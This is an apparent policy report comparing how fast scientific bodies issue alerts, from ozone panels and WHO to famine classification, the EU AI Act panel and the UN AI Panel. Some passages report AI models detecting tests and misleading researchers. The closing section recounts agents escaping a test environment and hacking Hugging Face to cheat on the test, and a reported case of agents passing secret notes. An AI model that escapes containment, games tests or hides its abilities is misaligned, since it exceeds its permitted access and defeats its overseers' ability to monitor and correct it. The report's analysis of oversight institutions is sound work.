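The reanalysis confirmed the alarm about Antarctica, where more than half of the ozone was disappearing in spring, and the evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the main cause. But the satellite figures for the rest of the world had overstated the loss. The instruments relied on a diffuser plate that deteriorated in orbit, and the earlier analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how fast this happened. They had calculated a loss of about 1% a year, or some 7% over the seven years to October 1985.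 When the panel corrected the satellite data against instruments on the ground, the loss came to 2 or 3%, and part of that was due to the sun's natural cycle.

A panel that felt obliged to issue an alert within a month of the two reports would have been right about Antarctica, but it might well have overstated the global loss by a factor of two or three. If it had, CFC manufacturers could have pointed to a real error when the correction came. Anyone who wants quick alerts has to either accept some mistakes of this kind or limit the alert to the better-supported claim. In 1985, a panel could have done the latter by warning about Antarctica and leaving the satellite figures for later.

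Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987, six months before the panel's summary came out. The panel's findings seem to have mattered more for what followed. It reported that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, where most people in rich countries live, had declined by 1.7 to 3.0% since 1969. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the chairman of DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, refused in early March 1988 to stop producing them. Three weeks later, after the panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. That September, a senior US official cited the panel when he called for cuts beyond those in the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

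The order of events suggests that a panel can influence people in power even if their delegates never negotiated its report. It doesn't prove that the panel changed DuPont's mind, since three senators were pressing the company and the United States ratified the treaty in the same month.

### CFC-11, a banned gas that came back

The second ozone case is closer to what people mean by an alert, because it concerned a specific and unexpected danger. CFC-11 was used mainly to make foam. The Montreal Protocol had ended its reported production worldwide by 2010, so emissions should have declined steadily as old foams and equipment leaked their remaining gas.

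Two networks of measuring stations track the gas, one run by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, and an international one called AGAGE. Its concentration had been falling by about 0.8% a year. After 2012 the fall slowed to about 0.5%, which sounds trivial but isn't. If $r$ is the yearly rate of decline, $\tau$ the average time that the gas survives in the air, $E$ the yearly emissions and $B$ the total amount in the air, then

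$$r = \frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{E}{B}.$$

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.9% a year. When the decline slowed from 0.8% to 0.5% a year, the share of the gas that emissions were replacing annually rose from 1.1% to 1.4%, so emissions must have risen by roughly a quarter.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues raised the alarm in a journal paper, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They used NOAA's measurements to estimate the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year, which fits the rough calculation. Somebody was probably making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and the team traced part of the increase to East Asia.

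The Montreal Protocol has its own Scientific Assessment Panel, which reports every four years and had a report due in 2018. The panel included the discovery, checked it against data from the AGAGE stations and reduced the estimate slightly, to about 10,000 tonnes a year. It had confirmed the finding within eight months, mostly because of lucky timing. A paper published a year later would have missed that report and might not have been assessed until 2022.

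In November 2018 the treaty's member governments asked the panel for a separate report on the subject, with a preliminary summary first, then an update, and the final version in late 2020. Independent scientists reviewed the text twice, in early 2020 and early 2021 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, 2021). The authors had asked for extra time because two new papers were awaiting publication in a journal. The papers came out in February 2021, and the panel issued its report that April, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. WMO released the document in July (NOAA, *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, 2021).

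The final report therefore appeared about 35 months after the alarm, even though it did not need government approval. Emissions had already fallen back in 2019 to their earlier level. The report attributed about 60% of the rise, and a similar share of the fall, to eastern China, with wide margins of error. It estimated that the episode would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by about a year.

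The 35 months were defensible because a report published on time in late 2020 would have lacked the papers on the fall in emissions, which were the best news in it and the most useful to governments. The report could wait because others had already raised the alarm. The *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* team at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found that more than 85% of the Chinese foam companies it surveyed admitted to using the gas, and China had tightened its controls. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat credits the drop to governments' swift response. It has an interest in that claim, but the timing supports it.

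The measure of elapsed time leaves out the longest delay. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but nobody told the public until 2018, even though the stations were measuring the gas every week, and some every hour. A slowdown of 0.3 percentage points is hard to tell from ordinary variation in the atmosphere until it has lasted several years.

Governments have since asked the panel about HFC-23, another industrial gas, and its second report on that subject appeared in September 2025. The gap between reported emissions and those inferred from atmospheric measurements was 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, according to *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry body's summary. The gap had been about the same the year before, so a panel can confirm a problem promptly and repeatedly without anybody fixing it.

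### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report is the AI Panel's closest counterpart. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the AI Panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025. It had 96 contributors and nearly 300 pages, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the report.

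That edition was out of date before it was published. In December 2024, after the writing deadline, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than any earlier model's on hard problems in programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note about o3 to the front of the report, which was published about six weeks after the announcement. A note like this is the simplest way to include results that arrive after the deadline. Readers have to treat it as the chair's judgement, though, because it didn't go through the much longer process used for the main text.

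Nine months later, on 15 October 2025, the team took a more systematic approach and published the first Key Update, a shorter report on what had changed most in AI capabilities and their risks since January (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Bengio explained in the foreword that a yearly report could no longer keep pace because AI can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks. The second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

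Two lead writers and 16 others wrote the first update, with another 23 researchers as senior advisers and 14 support staff in London and Montreal. Governments had a weaker role than they have at the IPCC. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio had final responsibility for the text. The update carries a disclaimer that it represents neither his views nor those of the governments that supported it.

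This arrangement sits between the IPCC's line-by-line approval and the AI Panel's complete independence. Officials learn what a report will say and can correct errors, but they can't block a sentence. This is useful for a body that wants governments to listen, because their nominees have already read the text when it comes out. However, giving them time to read it delays publication.

The first update was fairly current, with its newest facts two or three months old. It covered the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where several AI models reached gold-medal standard, and gave test scores as of August. But the series was less regular than its purpose suggests. Readers waited more than eight months for the first update, 41 days for the second, and another 70 days for the next full report. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from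 the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, announced that report on 3 February 2026. A danger that became public in February 2025 would have gone unreported until the first update, almost as long as under an annual schedule.

The updates were also not written as alerts. The most worrying finding in the first was that some models can recognise when they are being tested and then mislead researchers about their abilities. According to the update, only a few studies had found this, mostly in laboratories, and its meaning for everyday use was very uncertain. That is a careful assessment of an early result, but someone writing an alert would have had to decide whether the possibility was serious enough for companies to change their tests that month.

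The update lagged behind events on biological weapons. It recorded that several developers had already released their best models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Cyberattacks raised the same problem. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio gave an example from late 2025, when hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in cyberattacks. The second update came out around that time, but it covered safeguards in general. The team planned each update around a theme and did not devote one to any single event.

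The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its subject to emerging risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the work of the UN's AI Panel. Since Bengio has a leading role in both, the Key Updates are an obvious model for the Panel's thematic briefs. They suggest that a group of about 20 writers with good staff support can produce a sound report on a fast-changing subject every few months. They are weaker evidence that such a group would respond to an unplanned event.

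### Yearly climate figures from outside the IPCC

Climate scientists faced a milder version of the same problem. Governments negotiate about climate every year, but the IPCC publishes its full assessments years apart. Its faster format, the Technical Paper, can't fill the gap because it can't include new findings.

Some of the scientists who write those reports therefore started publishing the main figures in a journal themselves. The fourth of these annual papers, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 11 June 2026. Piers Forster had also worked on the 1.5°C report. He and his colleagues estimated that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C as of 2025 and that warming would pass 1.5°C in about four years.

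More than 70 scientists from 17 countries contributed to the paper, EU Reporter notes, yet they finished it 162 days after the end of the year it describes. They were probably able to work this quickly mainly because they didn't have to argue about methods. According to the Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25*, they follow the methods of the last IPCC assessment as closely as possible. The slower IPCC had already settled how to calculate human-caused warming, and the annual papers apply its method to new data.

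The papers don't carry the IPCC's name or have governments' approval. They cover a set of indicators and leave out most of what the IPCC assesses, such as the effects of warming on harvests and cities. Journal reviewers check the work. Since 2026 the EU's Copernicus climate service has paid for it under contract, which makes the series more secure but also dependent on one funder.

The AI Panel could divide the work of tracking AI trends in the same way. It could use an annual report to agree on a handful of measures, such as the length of tasks that AI systems complete or their success at breaking into test networks, and on how to calculate each one. A few members could then update the figures every month or two. If the Panel had also agreed in advance which level would be alarming, it might need only a page and little debate to announce that AI had reached that level.

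The weak point is that AI tests quickly become too easy. The best systems can go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores in a year or two, after which the test can no longer measure improvement. Carbon dioxide measurements don't have this problem, because a tonne is the same in 2026 as in 1990. The Panel would have to keep replacing its measures, and each replacement would reopen the argument about methods.

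### What separates the fast reports from the slow ones

The table compares the cases. The starting date in each is a matter of judgement. For the climate paper, it is the end of the year the data cover, and for the Key Update, it is the date of the mathematics results.

| Text | Key facts public | Published | Elapsed time | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone Trends Panel | 1985 | 15 March 1988 | 26 months or more | reanalysis of the raw data |
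| CFC-11 report | May 2018 | April 2021 | about 35 months | two peer reviews |
| IPBES pandemic report | 11 March 2020 | 29 October 2020 | 232 days | 66 reviewers in 15 days |
| Chair's note on o3 | December 2024 | January 2025 | about 6 weeks | responsibility of the chair |
| First Key Update | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | about 3 months | advisers and government nominees |
| Climate indicators | end of 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 162 days | journal peer review |

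The number of authors is a poor guide to how long a report will take, although small groups are easier to convene at short notice. The CFC-11 report had only 11 authors and took the longest, while more than 70 people produced the climate paper in under six months.

Skipping government approval seems to make reports faster. The IPCC special reports and IPBES assessments compared earlier all went through approval and took at least two years from the go-ahead, while four of these six texts took less than eight months. But all six skipped approval, so that can't explain why some were so much faster than others. Skipping approval looks necessary for producing a report within a few months, but it isn't enough.

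The two groups differ most clearly in whether the evidence was ready. The IPBES report could draw on existing research, and the climate scientists had settled methods and a full year of data. The Key Update added to a report that was nine months old. Both ozone panels had to produce or wait for new evidence. Even when a subject is familiar, the evidence may not be ready. Scientists had measured CFC-11 for four decades and still needed two more papers to establish that emissions had fallen.

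Six cases are weak evidence for these conclusions, and they are the cases people remember. A panel that tried to publish something urgent but gave up after a month of disagreement would have produced no report to include in the table.

Defenders of the slow process can object more fundamentally that the quick texts aren't really panel reports, because each one gave up the endorsement that sets a panel apart. IPBES printed a disclaimer, the climate scientists left the IPCC's name off their paper, and one man wrote the o3 note. On this view, the cases show only the undisputed point that scientists can write quickly when they aren't speaking for a panel.

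The objection is sound for IPBES, where a workshop report has a lower status than an approved assessment. It is weaker for the AI Panel, because governments don't approve the panel's annual report either. A brief therefore loses no status by lacking their approval. But a hurried brief could lack the agreement of all 40 members, or the outside review that gives readers some protection against a mistake like the one about the satellites.

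Outside review and revision of the IPBES report took 27 days, but that report was long and drew 1,400 comments. Judging roughly from that timetable, a panel that already had the evidence might finish a careful two-page brief in under three weeks, with a week for drafting, a week for review and a few days for corrections. That would be quick enough for many jumps in AI capability but much too slow for an attack in progress. Obtaining logs or test results from a company would add to the time.

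In both ozone cases, scientists outside the panel gave the first warning by publishing what they had found with their own instruments. Neither panel had to decide alone, on early evidence, whether to alarm the public. The panels could spend years checking because governments and companies already knew that something was wrong.

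## The case for giving the alarm to a separate body or channel

Some people would make the division of labour in the ozone cases a rule, so that a panel supplies the knowledge and somebody else issues the warnings. Three existing systems work roughly like this. The EU's AI law lets a group of scientists send formal alerts to a regulator. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on one official to declare a health emergency. The international system for measuring hunger can publish an alert before it has enough evidence to classify a famine.

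### Why the two jobs need different rules

Issuing alarms means being wrong quite often, which is a problem for an assessment panel that depends on being right. At a threshold of about 5%, as in the earlier example, a body that met only borderline dangers would issue about 20 false alarms for every true one, even if every decision to warn was correct. In practice, dangers would often be more likely than that, so the body's record would be better. But a scientific panel with even close to 20 false alarms per true one would struggle to get governments to believe its annual report.

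Assessments and alerts also need different people and procedures. An assessment gets better as more regions, disciplines and dissenters contribute, even if they take months. An alert needs a deadline, someone who answers for the decision, and a few people who can meet at a day's notice. It also needs a quick way to withdraw or correct a warning, since the first facts about an incident are often incomplete. Unlike the AI Panel, a separate body could be allowed to tell people what to do.

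Someone would still bear the consequences of mistakes if the alarm moved elsewhere. A body whose only task is to warn may worry more about missing dangers than about causing disruption, and readers would then learn to discount its alerts. An official who depends on governments for money and cooperation has the opposite incentive, to wait until the evidence is beyond dispute. The three existing systems have dealt with these pressures in different ways.

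### How a qualified alert works in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office, and the Act lets the panel send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model.

The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

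- the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- the model meets the Act's conditions for models with systemic risk, which carry extra duties for the developer.

The second ground concerns how the law should classify a model and doesn't require any sign of danger. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also add models below that level if their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

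The first ground is closer to an alarm, and its standard of proof is low. The panel must name a contact at the company, describe the relevant facts and explain its reasons. The law doesn't require a peer-reviewed study or an agreed account of the cause, so a suspicion that would appear in an assessment only as an open question could justify an alert. But the alert has to be about an identifiable model, so it would be harder to issue one about an industry-wide trend, such as agents from several companies getting better at hiding what they do.

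The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows members to begin preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. At least a simple majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 members, must then vote to send it. The Commission justifies this threshold by citing the possible consequences for the company concerned. The panel may also adopt rules for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This could save days, since a majority of members may be slow to reply.

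Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to either open measures against the company or close the alert. But the Office can ask the panel for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert is then incomplete until the panel answers. A cautious Office could therefore take much longer than two weeks.

Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself or ask the company to take measures. The panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on what to do. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

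If members take one week to draft an alert and vote on it, the Office's decision could come three weeks after they started, and it might only be to send the company questions. A well-prepared panel would need about three weeks to write and check a two-page brief, so the EU's procedure is not much faster. But under that procedure, a regulator with legal powers receives the warning and has to make a decision about it.

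### Gaps in the procedure

A qualified alert may remain confidential. The panel sends it to the Office through a secure interface, and the regulation's list of documents for publication doesn't explicitly include alerts. There is good reason for secrecy, because publicly describing a model's weakness might help attackers before the company can fix it. But hospitals and banks that use similar systems would learn nothing from the alert unless the Office chose to tell them.

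The regulation also does not require the Office to explain why it closes an alert, although the Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for company information. The panel could therefore warn of a danger and see the alert closed within two weeks without learning why. Its members' duty of confidentiality could then make it difficult to take the evidence to the press.

To obtain evidence from a company, the member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs authorisation from at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the company gets a deadline to reply. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see the material. Under the current rules, most of the 31 people who vote for an alert based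 on such material would have to trust their colleagues' account of it.

The payment rules also discourage initiative. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, but members who start an alert themselves appear to receive only travel expenses, even though that work is what an early-warning system most needs from them.

These faults are in the details, and the Commission could fix most of them without changing the AI Act. It could require reasons for closing an alert, pay for the work and publish a short notice once a risk was under control.

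### The EU panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. In some of them, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

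On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission, it also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people can still monitor how models reach their decisions. Members then suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

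The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 don't mention a qualified alert, though the Commission might not have announced one. The panel may have had little reason to send one, because the press had reported the incidents and the AI Office could already question the companies without an alert. The procedure is most valuable when a panel member notices something the Office has missed, and there has been no public example of that in 2026.

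The members first met in person on 23 November, when they were still deciding the scope of their initial work on cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control and other subjects. The panel is too new to show whether the design works.

The incidents raised a legal doubt that affects future alerts. While the EU was investigating agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their developers are testing them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Reuters on 9 October that the Act was sufficient for risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). If the Act does not cover models under test, the AI Office would have no clear power to act on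 an alert about one, even if the panel sent it in time.

### WHO: a committee advises and one person decides

At WHO, one person, the Director-General, decides whether to declare an international health emergency. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event may be such an emergency. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. The Director-General then convenes an emergency committee of outside experts chosen for the disease in question.

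The committee considers whether the event is extraordinary, whether it threatens other countries by spreading, and whether it may need a coordinated international response. It advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations to governments, for instance on travel or testing, but these are not legally binding.

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided, and some thought it was too early to declare an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January and advised him to declare an emergency, which he did that day. Between the meetings, confirmed cases in China rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700, partly because of wider testing.

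A week is much faster than the 232 days that IPBES needed for its pandemic report. But the delay mattered because the outbreak grew more than tenfold in that week, and the treaty had not required Tedros to wait for his advisers to agree. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though another committee was split and more of its members opposed a declaration than supported one. A single decision-maker can resolve a scientific deadlock within hours, but whether he does so depends on his judgement, his nerve and his relations with the governments concerned.

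The January 2020 committee also objected that it could advise only an emergency or no emergency, and it suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Governments have since added a level called a pandemic emergency, but it is for events worse than an ordinary emergency. WHO still has no formal declaration for a danger that looks serious but remains uncertain. An AI alarm with a single level would put its experts in the same position, because early evidence about a new capability will often point to a serious but uncertain danger.

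The closest UN counterpart to the Director-General would be the Secretary-General. Under the UN Charter, he can already bring any matter that may threaten international peace and security to the Security Council's attention. The AI Panel could advise him privately on whether an AI danger had reached that point, and he would take responsibility for saying so. WHO's 24-hour rule would be harder to copy, because governments agreed in a treaty to report outbreaks to WHO, but neither they nor AI companies have a comparable duty to report AI incidents to the UN.

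### Famine: an alert before the classification

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to rate hunger on a scale from 1 to 5. Phase 5 for an area means famine. The system has fixed thresholds for that rating:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, or 15% if health workers measure the upper arm instead of weight and height;
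- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

A committee of independent experts reviews the evidence before the IPC uses the word "famine", because the word has such weight. The review takes time, and surveys are hardest to carry out where people are starving. The IPC can therefore issue an alert first, which draws attention to a rapidly worsening situation but does not classify it.

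The IPC issued an alert for Gaza on 29 July 2025, warning that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding. Food consumption had passed the famine threshold in most of the territory, and child malnutrition had passed its threshold in Gaza City. The alert also called for an end to the fighting and for unhindered aid. On 22 August, 24 days later, the IPC classified Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, as being in famine. Direct figures on deaths were still incomplete, so the experts inferred from other evidence that the third threshold, for deaths, had been passed.

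In a place at the threshold for deaths, about 48 people in every 10,000 would die in the 24 days between the alert and the classification. The alert let aid agencies and governments respond to strong but partial evidence, while the classification kept its strict meaning. Readers who distrusted the alert could check it against the fuller analysis in August. The two statements agreed, which probably makes the next alert more credible, but one success is little evidence of how often such alerts are false.

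Governments can still obstruct a system that has separate procedures. The IPC's country analyses usually come from a working group led by the national government. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC, one day before the expert committee reported famine in at least five areas of the country. The committee published its findings anyway, because it didn't need the government's approval. But a government that withdraws can make the next survey much harder by refusing access or data. Companies could use the same tactic against an AI alarm body, because they hold most of the evidence about their own models.

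The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | EU qualified alert | WHO emergency | IPC famine alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | members of the scientific panel | the Director-General, after a government's notice or other reports | analysts in the IPC system |
| Evidence | reason to suspect a concrete risk from one model | expert judgement on three criteria | signs of rapid worsening, such as some famine thresholds passed |
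| Who decides | a majority of the panel sends it, and the AI Office chooses whether to act | the Director-General | the IPC, before any classification |
| Speed | two weeks for the Office to process a complete alert | 7 days from divided advice to declaration in 2020 | 24 days ahead of the classification in 2025 |
| What follows | questions, evaluations or measures | advice that doesn't bind governments | pressure for aid, with no legal duties |

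None of these systems leaves alerts to an organisation independent of the scientists. The EU's panel both advises and issues alerts, the WHO official who issues alerts takes advice from a committee of specialists, and the IPC issues both alerts and classifications. They do, however, use separate rules for assessments and alerts. These examples weaken the case for a new alert organisation but support the narrower claim that alerts need their own procedure and standard of proof.

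### Two tracks for assessing AI

Researchers were discussing how to divide this work for AI before the UN created its panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, published the paper, which grew out of a workshop it held with Oxford researchers in July 2024.

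One argument for a separate body is that no single body can produce a good scientific account of AI risks, because the requirements conflict. Including many governments wins political support but slows the work down. Covering every subject that matters to somebody makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the report more rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

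One proposal would split the work into two tracks. The UN would produce a broad report on AI every several years, with governments closely involved in the text, as they are at the IPCC. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI, and independent scientists would control the content. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little say over the answers.

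Pouget and colleagues opposed giving both tracks to the UN, because political disputes over the broad report could slow the expert one and compromise its independence. Coordination would have to be light for the same reason. The two bodies could share some advisers and staff, or sign an agreement under which the UN asks for the yearly expert report as a source for its own. But if the expert report couldn't appear until the UN process had reached a certain point, delays at the UN would delay it too.

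They considered three hosts for the yearly report and found drawbacks in each. The government institutes that test AI for safety have the technical staff but represent a small group of mostly rich countries. The OECD, a group of 38 mainly wealthy states, has long experience of yearly expert reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which connects national academies and scientific unions, is less politically contentious but often depends on funding for single projects.

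The UN chose differently. Its AI Panel reports yearly and governments don't approve the text, so it looks more like the second track than the first. It also resembles the UN committee on radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues expected to work less well for AI. The General Assembly appoints that committee's scientists, and governments comment on its drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement was possible partly because radiation science is fairly stable, whereas AI changes quickly and involves large economic and security interests. The International AI Safety Report also continues, so there are now two fast assessments led by scientists and no slow one negotiated by governments.

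Both of Carnegie's tracks produce assessments, and even the yearly one would be too infrequent for urgent warnings. But Carnegie's argument for protecting a yearly report from the politics of a report issued every five years also applies to alerts, because a warning due within days would need at least as much protection from the politics of both.

### Quick reports from a working group

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would put the faster channel inside the UN panel. The Oxford team wrote it in April 2025 in response to a draft of the UN resolution. Trager had also helped to organise the Carnegie workshop.

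The proposed panel would have three layers. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write that report. Below the committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each would follow particular subjects, including the capabilities and risks of AI. The groups would meet every two weeks and publish regular reports every six months.

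A working group could also write an "ad hoc report" on an urgent topic in less than six months. The council and the expert committee could suggest topics, but the group's chair would make the final decision. Once the group approved the text, it would go out as a preliminary draft, followed by a final version after consultation with the expert committee. Governments could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority or attach dissenting footnotes, but they would have no vote on ad hoc reports.

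The preliminary label allows the text to be released early, much as an IPC alert allows early warning of famine. Readers know that the text carries the authority of some 20 specialists, and the final version can correct any mistakes without the whole panel having to retract anything. The proposal also allows each group up to three experts with industry ties, who may hear of new developments sooner than academics do.

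The reports would be less suitable as alerts because the working groups would decide by consensus, so one or two members could delay a text. The groups would also aim to represent all credible positions. This is reasonable in an assessment, but it could leave readers of a two-page warning unsure whether there is a danger. Morse and colleagues set no deadline for ad hoc reports, except that they should take less time than the usual six-month cycle.

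The AI Panel could try a version of this without a new resolution, since it used working groups for its first report and its mandate doesn't say how many members must agree to a brief. A group of six or seven could issue a preliminary brief in its own name if the other members had agreed to this in advance. But journalists might drop the word "preliminary" and report the brief as the view of the UN.

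### Calls for a new body

The incidents of 2026 led to more ambitious proposals. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would reportedly also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the signatories want made public eventually. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the AI Panel, was one of the signatories, so he supports having another institution do work that the Panel can't.

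A registry could be used to raise an alarm. If two companies reported that their agents had escaped in the same way, the registry's staff would be the first to see the pattern and could warn the rest of the industry. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September announcement, panel member Qinghua Lu made a related comparison to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reporting and independent scrutiny are established practice. She added that such methods may not be enough for agents that are becoming harder to monitor.

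Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders in an open letter to support the idea, according to Uuk. They also noted that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. An alarm body would need that capacity too, or it would often repeat what a company had chosen to disclose.

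### Rival voices, duplicated work and scientific standing

Several bodies may give the public different warnings about the same event. If a new alarm body called a model dangerous on Monday and the AI Panel found the evidence inconclusive on Thursday, companies and governments could quote whichever suited them. The IPC avoids most of this because one system issues both the alert and the classification, and it states in the alert that the classification is still to come. An AI alarm body would need a similar understanding with the Panel that an alarm reports a suspicion and the Panel's later finding reports what the evidence supports. The public might still hear a contradiction, but officials would know how to interpret the two statements.

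A less obvious problem with having several bodies issue warnings is that the same people can be behind them. Besides his work for the AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, Bengio sits on the EU's scientific panel and signed the October letter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's panel, was one of the researchers behind the Carnegie paper. The overlap is understandable in a young field, and it helps information travel between bodies. But if the same few experts had shaped warnings from three bodies, those warnings would be worth much less than three independent judgements.

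Assessment bodies already duplicate each other's work. At its November meeting, the EU panel planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The International AI Safety Report covers many of the same topics. Few people have deep experience of testing advanced AI, and most of those who advise panels do so alongside another job. A separate alarm body would compete for them unless it were a small office that called on the Panel's members when needed, much as WHO calls on its emergency committees. Such an office would cost little, but the alarm would then depend on the same busy people as the assessment.

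An alarm body without scientific standing would have a different weakness, since a company under suspicion could dismiss it. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, raised this worry about the EU's panel in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the Commission chose the panel's members. He objected to the national quotas that governments had insisted on. Each member state was to have at least one expert, and 48 of the 60 seats were reserved for Europeans. Zenner doubted that every small country had someone prepared for the most advanced AI, and he wanted more people with experience of testing models independently of the companies.

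The panel's membership looks better than he feared. Of the 60 members, 50 come from countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The other ten include specialists from the United States, Britain and Canada. The quotas may still have deprived the panel of some expertise, but an alert supported by 31 such people would be hard to dismiss.

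The famine system's alerts are credible largely because experts agreed on the thresholds in advance, so the argument in July 2025 was about measurements in Gaza, not the definition of famine. No comparable agreement exists on when an AI model's ability to break into networks or evade its overseers becomes an emergency. Morse and colleagues wanted their working group on risks to propose such thresholds, which a small alarm office could then apply. Thresholds would be of little help with a danger that nobody had thought to define. Someone would still have to make the kind of judgement that divided WHO's advisers in January 2020.

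## How fast the UN panel was on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The AI Panel has so far responded to one specific event. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, about a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test, without a human directing the individual steps.

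The brief came out 62 days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. That is faster than any group report that other panels issued without government approval. But both companies and a team of outside investigators had already published their accounts, and a British government institute had reported a similar incident of its own.

### The timeline

Early accounts disagree about some of the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on what OpenAI executives said on 5 August, dates the hack to 9 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a fuller chronology, which dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July. On 9 July the agents had got into an application on a different company's platform. The date of 11 July is more reliable because OpenAI compiled its chronology later, after an extensive investigation.

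Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

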